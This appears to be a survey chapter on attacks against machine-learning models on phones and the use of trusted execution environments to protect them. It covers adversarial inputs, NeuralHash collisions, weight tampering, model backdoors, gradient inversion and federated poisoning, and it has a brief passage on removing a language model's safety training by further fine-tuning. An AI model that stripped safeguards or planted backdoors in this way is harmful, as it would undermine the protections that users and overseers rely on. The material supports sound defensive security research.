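An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. Someone who has the model's weights can use them to work out which alterations will have the most effect.

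Suppose an app has to check that its camera is looking at a live person and not a photograph. It reduces the picture to two features, natural movement $x_1$ and screen glare $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and computes a score:

$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$$

The app accepts the person if $s$ is positive. A fraudster's photograph has $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, so it scores $0.8 - 1.5 + 0.5 = -0.2$ and the app rejects it. Suppose the fraudster can change each feature by at most 0.05. A fraudster who knows the weights will raise $x_1$ to 0.45 and lower $x_2$ to 0.45. The score becomes $0.9 - 1.35 + 0.5 = 0.05$, and the app accepts the photograph. One who does not know the weights might raise both features, which would lower the score to $-0.25$.

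If an attacker can change each feature by at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible change in the score is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

which in this case is $0.05 \times (2 + 3) = 0.25$. The sum grows with the number of features, so images are especially vulnerable. With 10,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 can shift the score by 1, and a person would hardly notice the difference.

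A neural network is nonlinear, but it behaves almost linearly over small changes. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient, which corresponds to $(2, -3)$ in the example, take a small step in that direction, and repeat. TensorFlow Lite files don't support computing gradients, because an app doesn't need them to run a model. This is only an inconvenience to the attacker, because a tool called REOM can convert the files into a form that does (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

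The camera check example is realistic. Sun and colleagues found that 872 of the apps they studied, 59% of those with on-device machine learning, used models to detect whether a live person was present. Over 100 apps used on-device models for banking and loans. A fraudster could extract such a model and practise fooling it in private before applying for a loan in someone else's name. Sun and colleagues described this risk but did not test it on a lender.

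### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among the photos users upload to iCloud. The phone would turn each photo into a 96-bit hash with a neural network called NeuralHash, then compare it with the hashes of known images. Unlike the hashes used in attestation, Apple's were designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. If an account had more than 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the images and could report the user to the police.

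The NeuralHash network was already on people's phones, in iOS 14.3 (Schneier, 2021, *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*). On 18 August, someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published details of how it worked and a tool for converting it to a standard format. Within hours there was a collision, two clearly different images with the same hash, which Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* credits to Cory Cornelius. Other researchers later used gradients to alter an image imperceptibly so that its hash matched that of another chosen image. In principle, someone could use this to send a victim innocent-looking pictures that the system would flag.

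Apple replied that the extracted network was a generic version, not the one it would use for iCloud, according to Motherboard's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. It also said this part of the system was not meant to be secret and researchers could inspect it to verify its behaviour. Once an account passed the threshold, a second, secret hash on Apple's servers would check the matches before any person saw them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute thought the worst an attacker could do was annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images. Educated Guesswork likewise concluded that the collision "doesn't really change the situation".

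Apple had a good answer to the collision. It had assumed from the start that people would study the network on the phone, so it kept the second check out of their reach. It still withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose that Apple has not disclosed.

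Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also found a weakness in NeuralHash using a method that needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. Because the number of pairs of images grows with the square of the number of images, a good 96-bit hash should produce its first accidental match after roughly $2^{48}$ images, or 280 trillion. Among unaltered photographs of faces, they found several matches between different pictures after only $2^{16}$, or about 65,000. Apple reproduced their results. Keeping NeuralHash inside a TEE would have made the gradient attacks harder, but it would not have prevented these matches.

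### Membership inference, tampering and the removal of safety training

Having the weights also makes membership inference easier, because the attacker can see exactly how confident the model is even if the app displays only its final answer. Nayan and colleagues include this among the harms of extraction, giving the example of an app that diagnoses skin cancer and diabetes, where the training records would be medical. They tested only extraction, so their results do not show how well membership inference works against real apps.

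An attacker who can write to the model file can change the model's behaviour. Agyemang and colleagues overwrote 16 bytes, or four weights, in a small Apple model that decides whether to group events or show the most recent ones. Its answer changed for seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth became a tie. They did this on a jailbroken virtual iPhone, one with Apple's restrictions removed. An iPhone checks a seal over its system files when it starts, but they found no further check when it loads a model. On an unmodified phone, even an attacker with full control of the running system could read the weights but not rewrite them. Restarting the jailbroken device restored the original behaviour, though an attacker who controls the startup process itself could make a change persist across restarts.

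Models in Android apps are easier to alter. *THEMIS* was designed to let app stores hide a mark of ownership in a model's weights, so that its owner could later prove a theft. The tool extracted the model, rebuilt it in a writable form, changed some weights and reassembled the app. Huang and colleagues succeeded with 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81%). An attacker could follow the same steps to do harm. The DeepPayload attack adds a branch to the network that detects a trigger, such as a particular sticker on a traffic sign, and changes the output only when the trigger is present, so the app seems normal in ordinary tests.

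A person who alters an app's model on their own phone mostly harms themselves, unless a bank or other company relies on the model's output. To harm other users, the attacker has to persuade them to install the altered app. Android will not accept it as an update to the original because its signature is different. A TEE could help with both problems if it verified the model before running it, even if the weights were public.

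Anyone who holds a language model's weights can also remove its safety training, the part of training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with making a weapon. The refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, so the attacker can train the model a little more, on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. This takes far less computation than the original training. An attacker with only black-box access is limited to looking for prompts that get around the refusals, and the model's owner may notice and block them.

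Leaks of the models now on phones would probably add little danger. *FlexServe* (2026) lists Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma among the families with published models small enough for phones, and anyone can already remove the safety training from those models. The danger would be greater if a phone held a model with more dangerous abilities than any public one.

### The case against worrying about the weights

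Some of the models in apps are not worth stealing because they are already public. Li and colleagues found 175 apps whose developers had taken a public model and changed only the file name. The researchers compared the apps' models with only 90 public ones and counted only exact matches, so they would have missed any that a developer had changed even slightly. Many of the language models that fit on phones are also public, apart from whatever a company has added by further training.

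If a developer starts from a public model, hiding the adapted weights may not prevent adversarial inputs either. Huang and colleagues' 2026 review describes an attack in which researchers identified the public models that apps' models were probably adapted from, then used similar models to design inputs that fooled 38 of 53 apps. Sometimes an attacker needs no model. Agyemang and colleagues changed the answers of one of Apple's spam filters on 13 of 20 test messages by inserting invisible characters into the text, without using the filter's weights.

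Black-box copying also remains possible. If the camera check in the example above displayed its score, three queries would be enough to copy the model. The input $(0, 0)$ gives 0.5, which is the constant. The input $(1, 0)$ gives 2.5, so the first weight is 2, and $(0, 1)$ gives −2.5, so the second is −3. A neural network takes many more queries, and the copy is usually imperfect, but a phone's owner can automate the queries and run them for weeks. Researchers have queried models in Android apps and used the answers to train substitutes good enough to design adversarial inputs against the originals.

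The 2026 review also argues that access to a model does not by itself let someone attack other people's phones. An attacker who has computed a perfect adversarial image must still get it in front of the victim's camera. This argument is weaker when the attacker is also the user, such as a fraudster applying for a loan, and it does not apply to copying the model.

Secrecy is therefore most valuable for a model that is expensive to develop, unlike any public model and hard to copy through queries. Some companies with such models wanted better protection than encryption but did not know how to get it. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models they had obtained, and five replied. Two of the five had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those two was waiting for hardware that could do it. A TEE was the obvious candidate, but code inside one could not easily use the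 phone's graphics processor, which 54% of the machine learning apps in the study used to run faster.

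## Splitting a model between the TEE and the ordinary side, 2018 to 2023

The simplest way to protect a model with a TEE is to run the whole model inside it. If the TEE works as intended, the phone's owner has only black-box access to the model.

But running a whole model in a TEE is very slow. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that found it can multiply latency by up to 50. They also tested three common image recognition networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, on a desktop PC with SGX and an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The networks processed 495, 289 and 103 images a second on the GPU. Inside SGX they processed 6.6, 7.7 and 1.6, which is 38 to 76 times slower and well below the rate of about 30 a second that an app needs to analyse live video.

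Much of the slowdown comes from losing the GPU. *ASGARD* (2025) points out that designs keeping the whole model in a TEE either run on the main processor alone or require substantial changes to the chip maker's closed software. GPUs with their own TEE exist, but they are expensive. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2023 paper, reports that in June 2024 an Nvidia H100 cost about $30,000, compared with less than $2,000 for a consumer RTX 4090. Secure memory is also limited. One phone-like board that researchers used had 16 MiB, with 14 MiB available to the protected program, enough for about 3.7 million weights at full precision.

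### What partition costs

Researchers therefore turned to partition, which means running part of a model in the TEE and the rest on a faster, untrusted chip. Suppose the TEE is 30 times slower than the GPU, the ratio that Zhang and colleagues use. If a fraction $f$ of the computation takes place in the TEE, the run time relative to using the GPU alone is

$$T = (1-f) + 30f = 1 + 29f$$

With 1% of its computation in the TEE, a model takes 1.29 times as long to run as it would entirely on the ordinary side. With 10% it takes 3.9 times as long, and with 20%, 6.8 times. These figures exclude the time needed to move data between the two sides, which can be considerable. Splitting a model is therefore attractive only if a small part of it contains most of what an attacker wants, and researchers had several ideas about which part that might be.

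### The last layers, the first layers or the largest weights

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) put a model's last layers in TrustZone to prevent membership inference, because earlier research had found that these layers reveal the most about individual training examples. The first layers learn general features, such as colours, that are useful for almost any picture. The ordinary side runs the early layers and puts the intermediate result in shared memory. The TEE reads it, runs the remaining layers with weights that only it can decrypt, and returns the answer. DarkneTZ can also train a model further on the device, and later researchers adapted the idea to federated learning.

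Mo and colleagues tested a strong attacker who could inspect every exposed layer and already knew half of the training examples. Against an unprotected AlexNet model, 84.7% of the pictures the attacker labelled as training examples were in fact training examples. Putting only the last layer in the TEE reduced this to 51.1%, about the same as guessing. Protecting the early layers instead made little difference. Hiding the last layer added about 3% to the processor time for inference.

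The AlexNet model was an easy target, however, because it scored 97.0% on its training pictures and only 43.9% on new ones. On a second dataset, the attack was right at most 56.7% of the time without protection, so protection had little room to help. When Mo and colleagues put as many layers in the TEE as would fit, a single inference took up to ten times as much processor time. They attributed this mainly to starting the TEE software, which an app could do in advance. They did not test model stealing.

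Serdab, also from 2020, runs a model's first layers in the TEE to hide a user's picture from the operator of a cloud server. Someone could reconstruct the picture from the output of the first few layers, so the TEE releases only later results, which are less recognisable. On a phone, hiding the picture doesn't help the company, because the person it distrusts is the one who supplies the picture.

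Magnitude (2022) selects individual weights instead of layers. It is based on the observation that a network's accuracy collapses if you add noise to a few important weights, which tend to be those furthest from zero. The TEE keeps the 1% of weights furthest from zero, and the ordinary side holds the rest in plain form.

### Slalom and the use of linear layers

The remaining designs separate the two steps of a layer's arithmetic. Researchers call the multiplication by weights a linear layer, and the simple function that follows, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, a non-linear layer. Non-linear layers take about 1.5% of the arithmetic, and linear layers take the rest. With linear layers, a TEE can also disguise numbers before sending them to a GPU and remove the disguise afterwards.

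*Slalom* (2018), by Tramèr and Boneh, used this to protect a user's data on a cloud server. Suppose a layer has the single weight 3 and the user's input is 5. The TEE picks a random mask, say 40, and sends the GPU the sum, 45. The GPU returns $3 \times 45 = 135$. The TEE has already worked out that the mask contributes $3 \times 40 = 120$, so it subtracts this and gets 15, the correct answer. The GPU never learns that the input was 5. In general, for a layer with weights $W$, input $h$ and mask $r$,

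$$W(h + r) - Wr = Wh$$

The TEE then runs the non-linear layer itself and masks the result again for the next linear layer. Each mask is a one-time pad, so it must be random and used only once.

*Slalom* also checks that the GPU has done the work correctly, using a method that Freivalds published in 1977. Before it starts, the TEE picks a secret random list of numbers $s$ and computes $Ws$. When the GPU returns $y$, which should equal $h^{\mathsf T}W$, the TEE tests whether

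$$y \cdot s = h \cdot (Ws)$$

A correct $y$ always passes the test, and a wrong one is very unlikely to pass if $s$ comes from a large enough range of numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the test takes about 2,000 multiplications, whereas repeating the layer would take a million. Mo and colleagues report that Tramèr and Boneh made private, verifiable inference 4 to 11 times faster this way.

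Slalom protects the input and the integrity of the computation, but it leaves the weights, such as the 3 in the example above, unprotected in the GPU's memory. This made sense on a cloud server, where the operator might already have the model, but on a phone it would let the owner copy the model.

### SOTER and ShadowNet

To hide the weights as well, designers had to disguise them before giving them to the GPU. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) placed 20% of the layers, chosen at random, in the TEE and multiplied the weights of the others by secret numbers. If the secret number is 5, the weights 2 and −3 become 10 and −15, and the TEE divides the layer's output by 5 to get the right result. *SOTER* can also detect tampering outside the TEE, and it preserved full accuracy in tests on six models. The disguise is weak, however, because multiplying every weight in a layer by the same number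 leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

*ShadowNet* (2020) keeps the non-linear layers in the TEE and disguises all the linear ones. Three of the researchers who surveyed unprotected app models helped to write it. Its working version uses TensorFlow Lite and OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone. The weights in an image recognition layer come in groups called filters, each of which detects one pattern. ShadowNet adds random numbers, called masks, to each filter, then shuffles the disguised filters and the masks together. The masks are included because the GPU has to process them too for the TEE to subtract their effect.

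In the configuration that Zhang and colleagues tested, a layer with ten filters has only two masks, so several filters share each one. If a filter is (0.1, −0.2) and its mask is (7, 4), the GPU receives (7.1, 3.8) and, elsewhere in the set, (7, 4). Subtracting the second from the first gives the original filter. An attacker doesn't know which entries belong together but can try every pair. The difference is conspicuously small when both entries contain the same mask, because the mask cancels, and otherwise still consists of large random numbers.

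This recovers the filters but not their order. If the company adapted its model from a public one, the attacker can match each filter to the most similar filter in the public model, because further training usually changes a filter only slightly. Zhang and colleagues returned more than 95% of the filters to their correct positions this way.

### The 2023 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 designs and found ten that were suited to protecting a model from the device's owner or could be adapted to do so. They tested DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet to represent five types, and set up each design as its own paper described. The most important difference from earlier tests was that their attacker had access to public pretrained models.

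Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE and can work out the network's architecture. The attacker can also submit pictures to the shielded model for labelling, but fewer than 1% of the number in its training set. The model returns only a label, such as "cat", without a confidence score. To check that label-only output was realistic, they looked up the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight tasks and found that all of them displayed only labels. The 24 entries cover 20 apps, because some apps appear under several tasks.

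The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
2. The attacker replaces its weights with all the weights of the target that are readable outside the TEE, after removing ShadowNet's disguise where necessary.
3. The attacker collects labels from the target and uses them to train the combined model, which becomes the surrogate.
4. For membership inference, the attacker checks how confident the surrogate is about a given record. If the original was unusually confident about its training examples, the surrogate may have inherited this.

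For comparison, a black-box attacker had the same public model and the same number of labels but none of the target's weights. An attacker against an unshielded model could copy the whole model.

The main tests used AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, each trained on four datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10 contain ordinary pictures in 10, 100 and 10 classes respectively. UTKFace contains faces, which the models sorted into four racial categories. The table gives the surrogate's raw accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, followed by averages over all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the membership tests, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

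| Design | Protected by the TEE | Surrogate's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Surrogate's accuracy relative to black-box, average | Accuracy of membership inference, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28× | 70% |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 70.1% | 3.92× | 64% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 78.0% | 4.03× | 67% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights, non-linear layers | 74.8% | 3.91× | 62% |
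| SOTER | Random 20% of layers | 79.3% | 3.76× | 58% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers | 78.5% | 4.28× | 70% |
| Whole model | Everything | 15.4% | 1.00× | 50% |

Surrogate models built against the five designs were 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as those built with black-box access. ShadowNet had the highest ratio, 4.28, which was the same as with no shield, so on average it gave no protection against this attacker. Li and colleagues later added two larger networks, for a total of 20 combinations, and got similar results. The ratios were 3.85 to 4.56 for the designs and 4.57 with no shield.

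The multiples depend partly on how few labels the attacker had. One percent of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training pictures is 500, or five for each class, so it is unsurprising that a black-box attacker learned little. A phone's owner who ran queries for weeks would do better and narrow the gap. The raw accuracies are more direct evidence against partition. A thief would probably settle for a model that is right 70.1% of the time instead of 81.6%, especially after so little work.

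The membership results contrast with those Mo and colleagues had reported for DarkneTZ. Against ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the new attack was right 81.1% of the time even with the last layer in the TEE, almost as often as with no shield. The two studies used different models and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the results probably differ because the attacker in the benchmark could train a substitute for the hidden layer without seeing it. SOTER did best on this test, but it kept a fifth of the layers in the slow TEE.

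The benchmark's target models had all started as public models. Some of these designs might protect a network better if a company trained it from scratch and kept every version secret, because an attacker would have no closely related model to fill in the missing parts. The benchmark did not test this case, but its targets do resemble the many app models that developers adapted from public ones.

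### How much of the model needs protection

An obvious response is to put more of the model in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues increased the protected share in steps until the attacks did little better than black-box attacks, then measured how much of the computation had moved into the TEE. They left out ShadowNet because it has no setting for the protected share.

When AlexNet's layers were placed in the TEE from the last layer backwards, resisting theft required running 39.44% of the computation there on STL10 and UTKFace. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it required 100%, so splitting the model saved no TEE computation. By the formula above, running 39.44% in the TEE takes about 12 times the original run time. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the share each design required ranged from 82% to 95%.

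Li and colleagues found that Magnitude's usual setting worked well for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, where a surrogate was only 14.3% accurate, close to the 12.1% of a black-box copy. With the same network and setting on CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 74.7%, not far below the 80.9% of an unshielded model. Nothing obvious about the two datasets predicts this difference. A developer would therefore have to attack each model at several settings to find out how much of it to protect, and repeat the work after retraining it.

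Preventing membership inference required less protection than preventing copying. When protection started from the last layer, protecting an average of 16.5% of the computation was enough, with a range from 3% to 24%. This supports the idea behind DarkneTZ that the last layers reveal the most about training examples, although protecting a single layer was not enough.

### Why partition failed

Zhang and colleagues attributed the weakness to the order of the steps in all five designs, where the developer first trains the model on private data and then decides which part to hide. Training adjusts weights in every layer, so whichever part goes into the TEE, the part outside still contains much of what the model learned from the data.

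The public model then lets the attacker replace what is missing. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, but its last layer for CIFAR-100 has only about 51,000. If only that layer is secret, the attacker already has more than 99% of the weights and can largely train a new last layer with a few hundred labelled pictures. If the first layers are secret, the public model's first layers are a good substitute because they tend to be general-purpose. If the largest 1% of the weights are secret, the public model supplies approximate values for them.

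### TEESlice

TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in the same paper, reverses the order. The developer freezes a public model, called the backbone, so that private data never changes its weights. Only small additional layers, called slices, learn from the private data, and these go into the TEE. An attacker who copies everything outside the TEE gets only the public backbone.

An earlier design, eNNclave, also used a public backbone but kept only its last layer private. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, accuracy fell by an average of 34%, presumably because a single layer cannot make up for a backbone not adapted to the task. TEESlice instead spreads its slices through the network. Each slice processes the output of one backbone layer and feeds the result into a layer at most two steps further on. A slice is about one-eighteenth the size of a backbone layer.

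The developer begins with many slices. Each has an importance factor that multiplies its output, and training adjusts the factors along with the weights while penalising complexity. The developer then deletes the slices with the smallest factors, retrains the rest and checks the accuracy. If it is still at least 99% of the original model's accuracy, the developer deletes more slices; otherwise, training continues without deletions. This process is meant to find the smallest private part of the model that maintains this accuracy. The developer doesn't need to test attacks during the process, because nothing outside the TEE depends on the private data.

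When the model runs, the GPU handles the backbone's linear layers and the TEE runs the slices and the non-linear layers. The backbone is public, but the data passing between the two sides still needs protection, because an attacker who collected enough of a slice's input-output pairs could solve for its weights. TEESlice therefore uses one-time pads as Slalom does, but to protect the model from the user rather than the user's data from a server. It also checks the GPU's results with Freivalds' method, since an attacker might alter them slightly and watch how the TEE responds.

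In the benchmark, surrogates built against TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as black-box copies. The surrogate scored 10.9% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.4% for the black-box copy, and 30.9% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.6%. Part of the VGG16 gap may arise because TEESlice replaced VGG16 with a ResNet18 backbone, so the two attackers were training different kinds of network. In a test with up to 30,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding.

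The one membership inference attack tested did no better than guessing against TEESlice or a fully shielded model, because the attacker had none of the privately trained weights. Other attacks can extract some information about members of the training set from labels alone, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### The cost and limits of TEESlice

On average, TEESlice put 4.95% of the computation in the TEE. This figure counts the slices but not other work, so run times estimated from it are too low. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the share was 5.33%, which would imply a run time about 2.5 times that of the GPU alone. The desktop PC actually processed 47 images a second with TEESlice and 289 without it, a factor of about 6. Moving data between the TEE and the ordinary side took 36% of the time, the non-linear layers took 21%, and the GPU's own work took less than 3%.

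TEESlice was still 18 times faster on average than running the whole model in SGX, and every model it protected could process more than 30 images a second. Zhang and colleagues did not measure it on a phone, where the TEE would normally be TrustZone and the processors are slower.

These speeds also leave out the preparation of the masks. The TEE can use each mask $r$ only once, and for each it needs $Wr$, which takes as much arithmetic to compute as the layer itself. If the TEE prepares its own masks, it does roughly as much slow work for each answer as it would with the whole backbone inside, though it can do that work earlier, perhaps while the phone is charging. The company can instead compute the values and send them to the phone, which uses bandwidth and storage. The paper's reviewers worried that a heavily used phone would run out of masks. Zhang and colleagues replied that it could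 request a new batch when fewer than 5% remained.

The models lost only 0.34% of their accuracy on average, excluding AlexNet, which improved because the ResNet18 backbone was a better network. But ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, more than the 1% loss the procedure was supposed to allow.

A company cannot apply TEESlice to a finished model. It has to train again from a public backbone, and one that suits the task has to exist. This would be feasible for Gemini Nano 4 if Google confined its private training to slices on top of the public Gemma 4. TEESlice would not help Apple, because the backbone itself would be what Apple needs to keep secret.

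Language models need some changes to the method. Li and colleagues use LoRA, a common technique that leaves a large table of weights alone and trains two narrow tables whose product is added to it. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, two strips of width 8 contain 256 times fewer weights. These strips serve as the slices. The harder problem is attention, the step in which a language model compares the tokens in a text with one another. It multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so masking them gives

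$$(x + r)(y + s) = xy + xs + ry + rs$$

The TEE can prepare only $rs$ in advance. To recover $xy$, it would also have to compute $xs$ and $ry$, which takes at least as much work as computing $xy$ directly. Li and colleagues therefore replace some attention steps with simpler ones that multiply data only by fixed weights. The simpler steps are less accurate, so training determines which attention steps to replace.

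All of these results assume that the TEE itself is secure. Zhang and colleagues did not consider side channels, such as timing and memory access patterns, which might reveal a slice's weights even if the partition has no flaws. Li and colleagues also excluded physical attacks, arguing that the effort might exceed the value of the model. The effort is less likely to exceed that value when millions of phones hold the same slices.

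## TEEs on the devices that take part in federated training, from 2020

The designs in the previous section protect a finished model on a user's device. From about 2020, researchers also used TEEs on devices during federated training, where there is more to protect. The user's data should stay secret, the organiser may want to hide the model from participants, and each update should be a genuine result of training. Most designs serve only one or two of these goals.

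### What an update reveals

Suppose a phone trains a single linear neuron, which computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from a private input $x$. Let $c$ be the rate at which the error $\ell$ changes with $z$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = c\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell / \partial w_i}{\partial \ell / \partial b} = x_i$$

If the input is (0.2, 0.9) and $c$ is 0.5, the weight gradients are 0.1 and 0.45 and the bias gradient is 0.5. Anyone who sees these numbers can recover the input by dividing the first two by the third. The same division works if the phone instead sends the changes in its weights and bias after one training step, because the step size cancels.

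Recovering a training example in this way is called gradient inversion. It is harder when the phone averages over a batch of examples. If the batch also includes a second input, (0.6, 0.1), with $c = 0.3$, the gradients add up to 0.28, 0.48 and 0.8, and the division gives (0.35, 0.6), a blend that matches neither input.

In many networks, though, a neuron outputs zero for some inputs, and those inputs add nothing to its gradient. If only one picture in the batch activates a neuron, the division recovers that picture exactly. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) starts with such pictures and subtracts their contribution from the total gradient. This leaves other neurons with only one unknown picture, and the process repeats. A server that only observed the update recovered 94–100% of the pictures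 in ImageNet batches of up to 128. Earlier attacks based on isolated pictures had recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the server tampered with the model.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the network's first layer connected every pixel to every neuron, its weights were still random, and the phone took a single training step. Most image recognition models do not have such a first layer, and in federated averaging a phone usually takes many steps.

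For other networks, an attacker can start with a random picture, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the picture until its gradient matches the one the phone sent. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed high-resolution pictures this way from the gradients of trained networks, and concluded that averaging over several pictures or training steps does not guarantee privacy.

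More recent tests of this method are less alarming. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the gradient from a single picture and the picture's correct label. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern ImageNet models, Swin-T. It recovered faint traces of colour from two others and noise from the remaining two. Small design choices mattered a great deal. One version of ResNet18 leaked recognisable pictures, while another with the same number of layers resisted the attack because its operations came in a different order.

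A server that follows the rules is unlikely to reconstruct photographs from a modern image model's updates, though this depends on the model. Valadi and colleagues studied only such servers and only image models. A malicious server can recover more by altering the weights it sends out, and *ARES* (2026) describes an attack that does this on large batches without changing the network's architecture. Updates to some language models, however, directly reveal which words a person typed.

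This uncertainty affected a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the model weights might expose patients' information, and the providers did not extend the project. Their data was tabular. Small networks with fully connected layers often process such data, and these networks are closer to the vulnerable case. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 rows of tabular data.

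### What a false update can do

The server also cannot directly check how a phone produced its update. Suppose 500 phones have equal influence and an attacker who controls one of them wants to move a weight by 0.1. The attacker can report a change of 50, which the averaging divides by 500. The server can cap the size of updates, but an attacker may stay under the cap and gradually add a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Other participants may only want to avoid work. *Emerging Paradigms for Securing Federated Learning Systems* (2025) describes free-riders, who skip some or all of the training but still collect the improved model.

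One defence is to discard unusual updates, but honest updates can also be unusual, for instance when they come from someone who types in two languages. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested several such defences in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. With FLTrust, one backdoor's success rate was 1.7% when all participants had similar pictures, but 28.3% when each had pictures from half the classes.

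Another defence, Krum, keeps only the update closest to the others. In a test with pictures of clothing, the backdoor worked 8.4% of the time with plain averaging and 97.8% with Krum. The attackers had designed their update to look typical, and once Krum selected it, no honest updates diluted it.

Poisoning may be less of a threat in practice than such tests suggest. Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation in which Shejwalkar and others found that several well-known attacks had much less effect under realistic conditions. But secure aggregation makes any attack harder to detect, because the server has access only to the sum of the updates.

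### PPFL and training one layer at a time

*PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021) used TEEs to keep participants' data secret from both the server's operator and other participants. Participants see a new version of the model every round. By comparing versions, one of them may be able to infer a property of other people's data, such as the gender of the people in their photographs, which is called property inference. An attacker can use any layer to do this, so PPFL protects each layer while it is being trained.

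Limited secure memory makes it hard to train a network inside a TEE. The secure memory of the phone-like board that Mo and colleagues used holds about 3.7 million weights, but training also needs a gradient for every weight, which halves that number. The TEE must also store each layer's input until it has computed that layer's gradient. PPFL trains one layer at a time so that the TEE doesn't have to hold the whole network.

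1. The server creates the first layer inside an SGX enclave, encrypts it and sends it to devices with enough secure memory.
2. Each device decrypts the layer inside TrustZone and attaches a small temporary classifier, which turns the layer's output into an answer so that the device can measure the error.
3. The TEE trains the layer and the classifier on the device's data, then encrypts the new weights and returns them.
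4. The server's enclave decrypts the weights from all the devices and averages them. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the layer stops improving or reaches a set number of rounds.
5. The server releases the finished layer unencrypted and begins the next one. From now on, each device's ordinary side runs the finished layers and passes their output to the TEE, which trains only the new layer and its classifier.

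Layers do not change once they are trained, so the TEE does not have to send error signals back to the part of the device outside the TEE. An attacker there sees neither the gradients nor the intermediate versions of a layer.

Mo and colleagues compared PPFL with ordinary federated training of a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10. PPFL reduced the AUC of property inference from 0.93 to about 0.5, roughly the level of guessing. AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The precision of membership inference fell from 87% to 51%, and attempts to reconstruct images produced only noise.

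The membership result depends on keeping the last layer in the TEE after training. DarkneTZ relied on the same protection, which an attack in the 2023 benchmark defeated by training a substitute for the hidden layer. Mo and colleagues did not test that attack on PPFL, so PPFL may protect membership less well than their result suggests.

PPFL does little to keep the model secret, because every participant eventually receives all the layers except perhaps the last. It also does not protect users from malware on their own phones, since the training examples stay outside the TEE. The phone's TEE mainly protects other people's data, traces of which are present in the shared layer. PPFL assumes that participants follow the rules, and Mo and colleagues left defenses against poisoning to future work.

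### What PPFL costs

Mo and colleagues report that using a TEE for PPFL added at most about 15% to processor time, 18% to memory use and 21% to energy use, compared with training one layer at a time outside a TEE. Most of PPFL's overhead comes from training layer by layer, because the device has to run the finished layers again and train a new classifier at every stage. The table compares one ordinary federated round with one PPFL round for every layer.

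| Network | Ordinary federated training | PPFL, all layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 45 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes | 2.4 |
| AlexNet | 1 hour 3 minutes | 3 hours 59 minutes | 3.8 |
| VGG9 | 48 minutes | 6 hours 5 minutes | 7.6 |

The devices processed one example at a time in this test, so larger batches would shorten the times. The delay might be acceptable on a phone that trains overnight, especially as the phone can contribute to a single layer while other devices handle the rest.

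To reach the same accuracy as ordinary training, PPFL needed on average 54% as many rounds and about the same amount of network traffic. This was possible because one or two layers and a classifier were often enough for these simple tasks, so training could stop early. Stopping early is less likely to work for a language model, which has dozens of layers.

After 50 rounds for each layer, AlexNet reached 74% accuracy, compared with 83% when trained in one place. When each participant had pictures from only two of the ten classes, VGG9's accuracy peaked at about 55% after the second layer and ended at 38%. Training two layers at a time helped, and it also cut the rounds AlexNet needed from 65% of the ordinary number to 18%, but it required more secure memory.

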